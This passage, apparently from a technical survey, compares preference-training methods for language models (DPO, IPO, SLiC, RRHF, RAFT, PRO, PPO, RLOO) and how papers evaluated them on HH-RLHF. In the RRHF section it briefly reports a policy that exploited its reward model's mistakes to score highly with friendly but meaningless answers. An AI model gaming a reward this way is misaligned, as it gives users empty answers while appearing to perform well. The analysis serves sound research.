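Each update raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. Its weight is $\beta$ times the predicted probability that the rejected answer is preferred, or 0.1 × 0.43 in the example. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

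In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model writes both answers in each pair, and people then compare them. When the model that wrote the answers is unavailable, as with HH-RLHF, the paper recommends fine-tuning a model on the chosen answers and using it as the reference.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If A's log-ratio were −10 and B's were −13, the loss would still be 0.55, although A would have become 22,000 times less probable. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes two remedies. One adds an SFT loss on the chosen answer, much as RRHF and PRO already do. The other, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the chosen answer's probability fails to rise, but the paper concludes that this method shares DPO's basic limitations.

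### SLiC and IPO

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) resembles RRHF with a margin. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, use the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_c \mid x) + \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{target}} \mid x).$$

The log-probabilities are summed over each answer's tokens, and the hinge loss stays above zero until the chosen answer leads by $\delta$, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, trains the model to imitate a target answer. It replaces a KL penalty, so training doesn't need a second copy of the model. In their experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, training directly on pairs written by other models made the summaries keep getting longer without stabilizing. Pairs sampled from their own SFT model did not cause this. HH-RLHF's pairs also come from other models, so the same problem could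 arise there.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) keeps DPO's reference model but sets a finite target for the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If all the labels for a pair agree, DPO's loss keeps falling as this gap widens, and the KL penalty in the objective it was derived from loses its effect. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) gives this overfitting as the reason for IPO.

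IPO replaces the reward with the probability that people would prefer an answer to one from some fixed source. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) allows any fixed policy as that source, while *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the reference model. The resulting loss is

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

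where $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target gap is 5. The gap of 3 between A and B gives a loss of 4. So would a gap of 7, and training would then pull the two answers back together. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that IPO's exact solution separates the influence of the reference model from that of the source of the compared answers. For HH-RLHF, that source is a series of Anthropic models from 2022.

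| Method | Score of an answer | When the ranking loss stops pushing | What anchors the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC | total log-probability | chosen answer leads by the margin | imitation of a target answer |
| RRHF | average log-probability | order is right | imitation of the best answer |
| PRO | average log-probability | never, but the push fades | imitation of the best answer |
| DPO | total log-ratio to the reference | never, but the push fades | reference model |
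| IPO | total log-ratio to the reference | gap reaches the target | reference model |

### Whether PPO and DPO have the same solutions

DPO is derived from PPO's objective, but Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that the two can produce different policies, because the policies PPO can reach are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss.

The first claim follows from the derivation. If we put the policy that best balances a reward model's scores against the KL penalty into the DPO loss, $Z(x)$ cancels, leaving the reward model's own loss. If that reward model fits the comparisons as well as possible, no policy can achieve a lower DPO loss, because every policy defines a reward model through its log-ratios. So if PPO can find a policy that exploits the reward model's mistakes, that policy also minimizes the DPO loss.

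For the second claim, Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and a single comparison, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This loss is zero whenever $b$ is zero, and $y_3$ does not appear in it. DPO could therefore put 90% of the probability on $y_3$, even though nobody has compared it with another answer. PPO's best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so it gives $y_3$ zero probability if the reference model does.

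The example depends on $y_3$ having zero probability under the reference model, but a language model gives every possible token some probability, so no answer is impossible. Suppose the reference probability of $y_3$ were 0.001, with the rest split evenly between $y_1$ and $y_2$. One comparison between $y_1$ and $y_2$ does not constrain the reward model's score for $y_3$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score just 0.84 above that of $y_1$ would make $y_3$ nine times as probable as $y_1$ under PPO's best policy, as in the DPO solution.

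Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, some policy's log-ratios can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. The reverse also holds: a policy that gives every answer a positive probability is the best policy for the reward $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_0)$. So if the reference model rules nothing out and the reward model can take any form, the two sets of solutions are the same. (Strictly, $b = 0$ would require an infinitely low reward for $y_2$, so with one unopposed comparison both methods only approach their solutions.)

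The remaining difference is in training. PPO samples answers from the current policy, so if $y_3$ becomes common, it will appear in a batch and incur the KL penalty. DPO trains only on the answers in the dataset. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible answers. Both the reward model and DPO overrated some answers that no comparison covered. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, whereas the KL penalty kept PPO from doing so. This is a toy experiment, but it supports the practical warning even when the reference probability is above zero.

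*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a similar counterexample, in which a policy scores better on DPO's objective while mostly producing the worst of three answers. The reference model again assigns that answer zero probability, so the same objection applies.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) identifies a problem that does not depend on a zero. Real models cannot represent every possible policy, because raising the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. The paper gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the first answer's probability lowers the second's.

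The dataset had 50 comparisons of the first and third answers but only 5 of each other pair. DPO ended with probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, so the best answer was the least likely. The average reward was 0.895, below the 1.0 that an even split would give. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO made the best answer the most likely and the average reward was 1.17. IPO also failed on the first dataset and succeeded on the second. Reinforcement learning with the true rewards, started from an even split, would move $\theta$ in the right direction regardless of the number of comparisons per pair. The example is artificial, but it shows that the mix of comparisons can change DPO's result even when every label is correct.

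### When the shared optimum is itself wrong

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if, for every pair in the data,

$$\log \frac{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)}{\beta}.$$

The condition means that RLHF's best policy must give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Under that policy, the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one equals the same difference under the reference model plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, this sum can stay negative, which means the best policy also favours the rejected answer.

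An earlier result contradicts the claim as stated. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove that if the data reflects the true proportion $\alpha$ of people who prefer $y_c$, and those preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, then perfect DPO and perfect RLHF both satisfy

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

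This holds for any reference model with positive probabilities. If 60% of people prefer the chosen answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the correction factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model makes the rejected answer 1,000 times as probable as the chosen one, both methods target a policy that still makes it about 17 times as probable, even though most people prefer the chosen answer.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that DPO's algebra works whichever answer the best policy favours. To prove that DPO and RLHF differ when their inequality fails, they show that pushing the two answers further apart would lower the DPO loss. But that step doesn't depend on the inequality failing, because it works for any pair whose labels all point the same way, including pairs that satisfy the inequality. The inequality is better understood as a test of whether the optimum that DPO and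 RLHF share ranks a pair the way people do.

It is still informative as such a test. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and $\beta = 0.1$, 45.5% of pairs failed it, though these pairs came from UltraFeedback, not HH-RLHF. The reference model's log preference had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the average correction from the reward was only 0.20.

That correction looks too small. It implies an average reward gap of 0.02, which is a 50.5% preference in the Bradley–Terry model, so the reward scores were probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. But even a gap of 1, which is a 73% preference, would give a correction of only 10, so many pairs would probably still fail. Part of the spread comes from length, since a longer answer has a lower total log-probability regardless of its quality.

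### How often trained policies rank pairs correctly

Chen and colleagues measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which a policy gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On 1,000 HH-RLHF test pairs, all 14 models, some preference-trained and some not, ranked 45% to 47% of pairs correctly by total log-probability and 49% to 53% by average log-probability. Tulu 2 7B scored 51.8% by average log-probability before DPO and 51.4% after.

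Anthropic's reward model scored the chosen answer higher in 67% to 74% of test pairs, so noisy labels alone do not explain the low figures. But many of the 14 models have no documented training data, and some may never have trained on HH-RLHF.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with DPO and tracked 1,000 pairs from the training set. In the Pythia run they present in detail, the loss fell steadily, but when the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in loss came from widening the gap between the two answers in pairs already ranked correctly.

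This can happen because the DPO loss rewards improvement relative to the reference model, whatever the starting point. In the earlier example, training multiplied the odds of A against B by about 20, and the loss fell to 0.55. If B was 100 times as probable as A before training, it is still about five times as probable afterward.

If the reference model favours the rejected answer by $c$ in log-probability, the policy ranks the pair correctly only if its loss is at or below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that threshold is 0.55 for $c = 3$, 0.13 for $c = 20$ and 0.007 for $c = 50$. IPO can leave a pair in the wrong order even when its loss is zero. At $\tau = 0.1$, this happens whenever $c$ is above 5.

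RRHF's ranking loss does not have this flaw, because it has no reference model and reaches zero only when the answers' average log-probabilities are in the right order or tied. But the policy generates answers according to their total probabilities, which can still be in the wrong order.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how well a perfectly trained policy would do, using data with several human votes per pair. For most models, the median over a range of $\beta$ values was above 90%, compared with the 40% to 54% they observed. This may overstate the gap, because they treated a unanimous vote from as few as four people as a 99.9% preference. At $\beta = 0.1$, a 99.9% preference shifts the log odds by 69, while a true preference of 85% would shift them by 17.

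Low ranking accuracy does not prove that a policy writes bad answers, because the test uses two fixed answers that the policy might never write. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate (as judged by GPT-4) rose together. Once the model's weights had moved far enough from those of the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

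Researchers have since responded to the problem in opposite ways. *FocalPO* (2025) gives more weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, on the reasoning that DPO emphasizes pairs it cannot fix. It notes that the DPO variants SimPO and ODPO also reduce the emphasis on wrongly ranked pairs, through a margin term. Yang and colleagues instead add a margin that keeps the training signal strong for pairs the reference model ranks wrongly. When they deliberately worsened the reference model by training it on rejected answers, DPO improved many pairs but still left them in the wrong order, while their method put most of them in the right order. With the ordinary reference model, their method's win rate exceeded DPO's by 0.55 points on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and by 3.7 points on another, Arena-Hard.

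## Reward scores in the papers that introduced the methods

The 2023 papers that introduced RRHF, RAFT and PRO tested the methods on HH-RLHF with models of about 7 billion parameters. In each paper's main comparison on that data, the new method got the highest average reward of any trained model. The papers differ in whether the reward model that scored the finished policies had also guided their training, and in how carefully they set up the rival methods.

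### RRHF: one reward model for training and testing

Yuan and colleagues started mainly from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions by imitating OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They used one public reward model, built on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, to rank the candidate answers for RRHF, supply the reward for PPO and score the finished models on test prompts. This reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one in 68.49% of test pairs.

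| Source of the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA, unmodified | −1.89 |
| Rejected answers in the dataset | −1.48 |
| Alpaca after SFT on the chosen answers | −1.46 |
| Chosen answers in the dataset | −1.24 |
| Alpaca, unmodified | −1.18 |
| Alpaca with PPO | −1.03 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, diverse beam search | −1.03 |
| Alpaca, best of 4 answers | −0.97 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, random sampling | −0.96 |

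The two RRHF rows differ only in how Alpaca generated its four candidate answers per prompt before training. Diverse beam search builds several answers in parallel and penalizes them for resembling each other, while random sampling is closer to what PPO did in the same experiment. RRHF ties with PPO when it uses diverse beam search and leads by 0.07 when it uses random sampling. Three training runs of the beam-search version scored −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05, so that lead is only slightly wider than the spread between runs. If the lead were the same on every prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that people prefer RRHF's answer to PPO's 51.7% of the time.

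The best-of-4 row involves no training. Unmodified Alpaca generated four answers to each question, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. This beat PPO and nearly matched the best RRHF model, but it requires generating four times as many answers.

Unmodified Alpaca also scores above the chosen answers. Anthropic's models wrote almost all of the dataset's answers, although Yuan and colleagues call them human-written. A chosen answer is only the better of two, and both may be poor. Alpaca had learned from a stronger model, so its answers may well be better. Or the reward model may favor Alpaca's style. The reward model's accuracy of 68.49% was measured on pairs of dataset answers, so it does not show how well the model compares a dataset answer with one of Alpaca's.

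Scoring above the chosen answers on this scale is not evidence of better-than-human answers. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so negative scores have no meaning on their own. A more useful yardstick is the average gap between the chosen and rejected answers in a pair, which is 0.24. The best RRHF model scored 0.22 higher than unmodified Alpaca, an improvement about as large as that gap.

SFT on the chosen answers lowered Alpaca's score from −1.18 to −1.46, almost as low as the score of the rejected answers. PPO then raised that model's score to −1.25, so the standard RLHF recipe of SFT followed by PPO scored lower than Alpaca with no further training. PPO scored much higher (−1.03) when it started from Alpaca directly, and much lower (−1.62) when it started from LLaMA. The choice of starting model therefore changed PPO's score by up to 0.59, more than eight times RRHF's largest lead over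 PPO.

RRHF depended less on the starting model than PPO did. Starting from LLaMA, it scored −1.34, well ahead of PPO. One likely reason is that RRHF also trained on the dataset's two answers, while PPO could learn only from what LLaMA wrote. LLaMA, Alpaca and the SFT model all scored −1.31 when Yuan and colleagues trained them with RRHF on only the dataset's answers. Alpaca scored −1.08 when they trained it with RRHF on only its own samples.

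RRHF's test score closely follows the quality of the best answers in its training data. Yuan and colleagues averaged the rewards of the highest-scored candidates for each training prompt. Across ten combinations of starting model and candidate answers, the trained model's test score was always within 0.08 of that average. The ranking loss still raised the score from −1.14, when the model only imitated the best candidate, to −1.03 with candidates from ordinary beam search. Generating new candidates from the trained model and repeating the procedure raised it to −0.96 in the second round and −0.94 in the third.

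Using the same reward model for training and scoring lets the test measure how well PPO and RRHF each optimized it. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RRHF can optimize a given reward model, and their results support that. But a policy can also raise its score by learning to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A version of RRHF that refreshed its samples during training scored 0.34, far above everything in the table, with friendly but meaningless answers.

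### RAFT: how PPO's settings change the gap

Dong and colleagues also used the same reward model for training and testing, but they built it themselves from the 3-billion-parameter Open-LLaMA. It ranked 75.48% of validation pairs correctly. They trained it on the dataset's training pairs and about half of its test pairs, reasoning that including test pairs would make it more reliable for judging answers to test prompts.

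All policies started from LLaMA-7B. After SFT on the chosen answers, the model scored 0.772 on 4,608 test prompts. PPO raised that to 2.077, and RAFT with 32 answers per prompt raised it to 2.294. If the score gaps were the same on every prompt, the formula would predict that people prefer PPO's answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time, and RAFT's to PPO's 55% of the time. Training on the reward therefore made a much larger difference than the choice between RAFT and PPO.

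The reward scores in the RAFT paper can't be compared directly with those in the RRHF paper. Dong and colleagues subtracted 4.82 from every score to bring the starting policy near zero, which doesn't affect the differences between scores but makes their absolute levels arbitrary. Under RAFT's reward model, chosen answers average 1.873 and rejected ones 0.156. This gap of 1.717 is about seven times the gap under RRHF's reward model. RAFT's lead of 0.217 over PPO is about an eighth of the gap in its own paper, while RRHF's smaller lead of 0.07 is more than a quarter of the corresponding gap.

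In both papers, a model trained to imitate the chosen answers (SFT) scored well below those answers on reward. Dong and colleagues' SFT model closed only about a third of the gap between the rejected and chosen answers. SFT is therefore an easy baseline to beat for any method that optimizes the reward directly.

Dong and colleagues describe the PPO entry in their main results as their best PPO model. It was not the one with the highest reward. It used a KL penalty with weight 0.1, and a second PPO model, with weight 0.05, scored about 2.16 (at some cost in perplexity). Further experiments with RAFT fill in the picture:

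| Method | Setting | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 8 answers, temperature 1.0, KL weight 0.1 | 2.029 |
| PPO | KL weight 0.1 | 2.077 |
| RAFT | 8 answers, temperature 1.0 | 2.143 |
| PPO | KL weight 0.05 | about 2.16 |
| RAFT | 8 answers, temperature 0.85 | 2.180 |
| RAFT | 8 answers, temperature 0.7 | 2.198 |
| RAFT | 16 answers, temperature 0.85 | 2.251 |
| RAFT | 32 answers, temperature 1.0 | 2.294 |
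| RAFT | 32 answers, temperature 0.85 | 2.329 |

Temperature controls how random the sampling is, so a lower temperature gives less varied answers. With 8 answers per prompt, RAFT scores below the better PPO model at a temperature of 1.0 and above it at 0.85 or 0.7. RAFT keeps a clear lead with 16 or 32 answers. Whether RAFT scores higher than PPO therefore depends on the number of answers, the temperature and PPO's KL weight. RAFT at a temperature of 0.85 also scored higher than the version in the paper's main results, so those results don't show RAFT's highest score.

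RAFT's main runs had no KL penalty. Adding one with a weight of 0.1 lowered the 8-answer version's reward to 2.029, below that of PPO with the same nominal weight. The two weights aren't quite equivalent, because PPO's implementation adjusted its weight during training, while RAFT used the penalty only to rank answers. But the comparison suggests that part of RAFT's advantage came from having no penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

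The two methods also differed in which weights they trained. RAFT updated all 7 billion parameters, whereas PPO updated only the weights that LoRA adds. Using LoRA may have limited how far PPO's policy moved, or it may have mattered very little. Dong and colleagues did not run PPO with full training or RAFT with LoRA on this task. Either run would have helped to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of using LoRA.

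RAFT beat PPO in less time, converging in 7.05 hours with 32 answers per prompt, against about 8.7 hours for the fastest PPO configuration. This is a fair practical comparison for someone with the same eight GPUs, but a weaker test of the algorithms themselves.

It is also unclear what the scores average over. *LMFlow* (Diao, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a software toolkit by largely the same research group, reports the same scores to three decimals for LLaMA, SFT, PPO and RAFT. But it describes a test on 2,000 samples, averaged over eight random seeds, while Dong and colleagues give the test size as 4,608. Since the scores are identical, the two descriptions are unlikely both to be right. An average over eight training runs would be much stronger evidence for a lead of 0.217 than a single run.

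### PRO: a held-out reward model

Song and colleagues used a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters for training and a different one with 6.9 billion for testing, "to avoid unfairness in evaluation". Exploiting the training model's quirks raises a policy's test score only if the test model shares them.

The two models may well share some biases. Both come from OpenAssistant, an open-source chat assistant project, and are built on the Pythia family of language models. OpenAssistant's published training settings for the test model include a tenth of Anthropic's comparisons, alongside other data. The test model is held out, meaning it did not guide training, but its scores are not an independent measure. If HH-RLHF's labels favour, say, a polite tone over useful content, a policy trained on them and the test model could both pick up that preference.

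Song and colleagues pass each score through the sigmoid function before averaging, so that a few extreme values don't dominate the average. On the resulting scale of 0 to 100, raising a raw score from 0 to 1 adds 23 points, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 3.

The arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores cancels when we compare two methods on the same prompts using plain averages, but not after the sigmoid. A prompt whose offset puts its scores near zero then affects the comparison much more than one whose scores are all high or all low. A higher score on any prompt still raises a method's average, but the size of its average lead depends partly on these offsets.

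All the trained models in the comparison started from LLaMA-7B and learned from the original HH-RLHF pairs. A later version of the paper added DPO. The helpful column in the table below averages the three helpful subsets, weighted by number of test prompts.

| Method | Harmless | Helpful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.96 | 46.2 | 48.83 |
| RLHF (PPO) | 55.05 | 46.7 | 48.93 |
| RRHF | 53.98 | 51.6 | 52.25 |
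| DPO | 54.43 | 52.1 | 52.75 |
| PRO | 62.96 | 52.5 | 55.35 |
| Alpaca, no HH-RLHF training | 53.03 | 52.6 | 52.72 |

PRO leads DPO by 2.60 points overall, mostly because of the harmless subset. That subset contains 2,312 of the 8,552 test prompts (27%), and PRO's 8.53-point lead on it accounts for about 2.31 points, or 89%, of the overall lead. On the helpful prompts, PRO leads by only 0.4 points on average, and DPO scores higher on helpful-base, the subset with answers from Anthropic's first model. Nearly four-fifths of PRO's lead over RRHF also comes from the harmless subset.

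Song and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easier to learn because it depends largely on style and politeness, while helpfulness requires specific knowledge that a small model may lack. That may explain why PRO's gain is larger on harmlessness than on helpfulness, but not why only PRO gained. RLHF, RRHF and DPO all scored below plain SFT on the harmless subset, even though they were trained on the same pairs. If harmlessness were simply easy to learn, we would expect at least one of them to improve on SFT. A few more training runs of each method would show whether PRO's lead on that subset is stable.

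PRO also used the training reward model to set its temperatures, which adjust the loss to the reward gap between answers. RRHF and DPO lacked this information, but it was probably not decisive, since removing the temperatures only lowered PRO's overall score to 55.04.

RLHF scored only 0.10 points higher than SFT, which is surprising because PPO raised the reward substantially in Dong and colleagues' experiment. The policy may have improved on the training reward model in ways that did not raise its score much on the test model, a problem that held-out tests are meant to detect. Or PPO may have been badly tuned and improved very little on either model. RLHF's score on the training reward model would help distinguish these explanations, but the main results include only the test model's scores.

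Most of these gains look modest next to Alpaca's scores. Without any training on HH-RLHF, Alpaca scored higher overall than the SFT, RLHF and RRHF models and only 0.03 points below DPO. On the helpful prompts it scored level with PRO, so training LLaMA with PRO on about 161,000 human comparisons raised its helpfulness score about as much as fine-tuning it on 52,000 instruction-following examples.

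### Adding answers from stronger models

Song and colleagues then added a third answer to every training prompt, from a different model, either Alpaca or ChatGPT. At the same time, they used the training reward model to rank all three answers, instead of relying on a worker's ranking.

The SFT baseline imitates the top-ranked of the three answers. The paper calls this "BoN", for best-of-n, but the candidates come from the dataset and the added model, not from the policy. The table below also includes CoH (chain of hindsight), which uses descriptions in the prompt to teach a model to distinguish the best answer from the worst.

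| Method | Original pairs | With Alpaca answers | With ChatGPT answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoH | 45.00 | 47.15 | 55.58 |
| SFT on the top answer | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| RLHF (PPO) | 48.93 | 57.28 | 58.65 |
| RRHF | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

Every method in the table scored between 9.7 and 15.0 points higher with ChatGPT's answers. On the original pairs, the largest gain over SFT was 6.5 points. SFT with ChatGPT's answers scored 8.5 points higher than PRO without them. Getting better answers would therefore raise the score on this test more than switching algorithms would.

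Trained with ChatGPT's answers, PRO scores within about half a point of ChatGPT, which scored 68.48. The paper presents this as an achievement for a 7-billion-parameter model, and it is, but much of it comes from imitating ChatGPT. PRO scored 4.1 points higher than the SFT baseline. The other 15 points of improvement over the original SFT score came with the new answers and rankings and required no preference algorithm.

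The added answers also changed the order of the methods. RRHF was 3.4 points ahead of SFT on the original pairs but 2.3 points behind it once Alpaca's answers were included. It led RLHF on the original pairs, trailed it with Alpaca's answers and led it again with ChatGPT's. Song and colleagues suggest that RRHF's pairwise loss makes less use of longer rankings. That could contribute, but it doesn't explain why RRHF does so much better against RLHF with ChatGPT's answers than with Alpaca's, since both extended datasets have three answers per prompt.

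DPO gained 6.5 points from Alpaca's answers, nearly twice as much as PRO, and reached 59.27, ahead of PRO's 58.72. However, the table's caption states that PRO "consistently acquires more reward than all fine-tuned baselines". That claim was true of the first version of the paper, which had no DPO results.

Adding the policy's own answers during training changed PRO's score little. The score fell from 55.35 to 54.20 on the original pairs and from 58.72 to 57.44 on the data with Alpaca's answers, but rose from 67.97 to 68.36 on the data with ChatGPT's answers. In the RRHF experiments, by contrast, adding Alpaca's own answers to the dataset pair raised the score from −1.31 to about −1.03, a gain larger than the average gap between chosen and rejected answers.

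The starting models probably explain some of this difference. RRHF started from Alpaca, whose answers already scored higher than the dataset's chosen answers under RRHF's reward model, so it had better answers to imitate. PRO started from the much weaker LLaMA. Song and colleagues also prevented newly generated answers from taking first place in the ranking, because the policy otherwise overfitted the training reward model. PRO could therefore use its own answers only as lower-ranked examples, not as the answer to imitate.

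A method's score can also depend on the answers used in training, which differ between papers. RRHF used six answers per prompt in its own paper and two or three in Song and colleagues' experiments. RAFT used only answers from its latest policy. These differences in training answers could explain a gap between RRHF's and RAFT's scores even if the reward models and test prompts were the same.

### How much tuning the rivals received

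In all three papers, the people who designed the new method also set up the methods it was compared with. Yuan and colleagues took PPO's settings from an example in the trlX software library, written for a different 6-billion-parameter model. For RRHF, they compared several ways of sampling answers and tried different weights on the ranking loss. Song and colleagues also followed trlX for their RLHF baseline, which improved on SFT by just 0.10 points.

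Dong and colleagues tuned PPO more thoroughly, searching over three KL weights, two learning rates and two numbers of passes over each batch. They varied RAFT's temperature and number of answers but left PPO's sampling settings at the library's defaults, because changing them seemed to disrupt the KL divergence estimate.

None of this casts doubt on the papers' central finding that each new method clearly raised a reward model's score. PRO did so under a reward model that was not used in its training. Experiments of this kind can establish such gains, and the results can also be a good reason to use a method that reaches a similar score with less memory or fewer settings to tune.

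A reward score in the paper that introduced a method cannot establish that the method is better than a rival that received less effort. The new method's lead is often no larger than the effect of an ordinary change to the rival's setup. In the RRHF paper, starting PPO from Alpaca instead of the SFT model raised PPO's score by 0.22, three times RRHF's best lead over PPO. In the RAFT paper, halving PPO's KL weight closed more than a third of the gap between PPO and RAFT's main result, even though PPO was still training only its added weights.

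## Later comparisons by other researchers

Several groups have compared these methods again since 2023. None of them designed RRHF, RAFT or PRO, though some had their own preferred method. Their results contradict the earlier rankings and each other. For example, PPO comes first in one study and last in another.

### PPO ahead, RRHF and PRO level with imitation

Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF and scored its answers to test prompts with a held-out OpenAssistant reward model, which appears to be the one Song and colleagues used to test PRO. Multiplying Xu and colleagues' scores by 100 seems to put them on the same scale as Song and colleagues' scores. Each method's lead over SFT is in brackets.

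| Method | Song and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.8 | 53.2 |
| RRHF | 52.3 (+3.4) | 52.3 (−0.9) |
| PRO | 55.4 (+6.5) | 52.9 (−0.3) |
| DPO | 52.8 (+3.9) | 61.1 (+7.9) |
| Iterative DPO | | 67.8 (+14.6) |
| PPO | 48.9 (+0.1) | 71.8 (+18.6) |

In iterative DPO, the policy generates new pairs of answers, a reward model picks the better answer in each pair, and DPO trains the policy on those pairs. The other DPO row uses the pairs already in the dataset.

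PPO is level with SFT in the earlier paper but far ahead of every other method in the later one, while PRO loses its lead. RRHF has the same score in both papers, but falls below SFT in the later one because the SFT baseline is 4.4 points higher. The higher baseline may be due to Llama 2 being a stronger starting model than LLaMA. RRHF and PRO trail SFT by so little that it is safer to call both methods level with it.

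GPT-4 gave a similar ranking on 100 random test prompts. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. PPO beat SFT 58 to 13 and DPO beat it 53 to 16, while PRO (34 to 33) and RRHF (29 to 34) were about even with SFT. GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO 42 to 30, with 28 ties. Two equally good methods would produce a gap that wide about one time in five, so this result is weak evidence on its own. Human raters, four per pair, also preferred PPO to DPO, 45 to 29. GPT-4 was instructed to judge only which answer was more helpful, even when the test prompt was an attack, so its verdicts are weak evidence about harmlessness.

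PPO barely beat SFT in Song and colleagues' experiment, and leaving out the tuning techniques that Xu and colleagues recommend can't explain why. They recommend normalizing the advantages, using large batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. On HH-RLHF, plain PPO already scored 70.6, and the three techniques together added only 1.2 points. They matter much more for writing code. On the easiest problems in a programming benchmark, SFT solved 38.6%, plain PPO solved 18.0%, and PPO with all three techniques solved 44.4%.

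The KL weight made more difference. PPO scored 70.5 with no penalty, about 72 with a weight of 0.05 or 0.1, and only 62.9 with 0.2. A poor choice of weight could therefore eliminate nearly all of PPO's lead over DPO, though PPO stayed well above SFT at every weight tested.

The choice of subset had an even larger effect. When trained on helpful-base alone, PPO scored 60.2 and DPO scored 54.4. PPO's drop from its full-data score was larger than its lead over DPO on the full data. Helpful-base has about a quarter of the pairs and no attacks, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of less data from that of different data.

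The paper's appendix gives detailed settings for PPO and DPO but none for RRHF or PRO. In 2023, PPO was the baseline run with borrowed settings, but here the older ranking methods may have been tuned less carefully. Training RRHF only on the dataset's two answers could also have lowered its score, because in its own paper it scored much better with sampled answers added.

### REINFORCE ahead and PPO last

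Ahmadian and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about PPO. They used two base models, Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA-7B, and a version of HH-RLHF with 112,000 training pairs. For 1,000 test prompts, GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the dataset's chosen answers. The lengths in the table are averages in tokens for the LLaMA models.

| Method | Win rate, Pythia | Win rate, LLaMA | Length |
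|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |
| RAFT, 4 answers | 42.1% | 63.3% | 62.4 |
| RLOO, 2 answers | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 |
| RAFT, 2 answers | 37.7% | 58.4% | 52.8 |
| DPO | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 |
| PPO | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |

The paper concludes that RLOO outperforms PPO, DPO and RAFT. It clearly beats PPO, but with four answers per prompt it leads RAFT by only 1.6 points on Pythia and 0.8 on LLaMA. Both leads are smaller than the margin of error for a win rate over 1,000 prompts, which is about 3 points either way. With two answers per prompt, the leads are 9.9 and 3.8 points, perhaps because RAFT then discards half of what it generates.

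These results differ from those of Xu and colleagues almost entirely on PPO. If we count a tie as half a win, their DPO model won 65.5% of its comparisons with the chosen answers, close to the 61.9% that DPO won here on LLaMA. Their PPO model won 67.5%, compared with 32.0% here. If the base model or the judge explained the difference, we would expect DPO's win rate to have changed as well.

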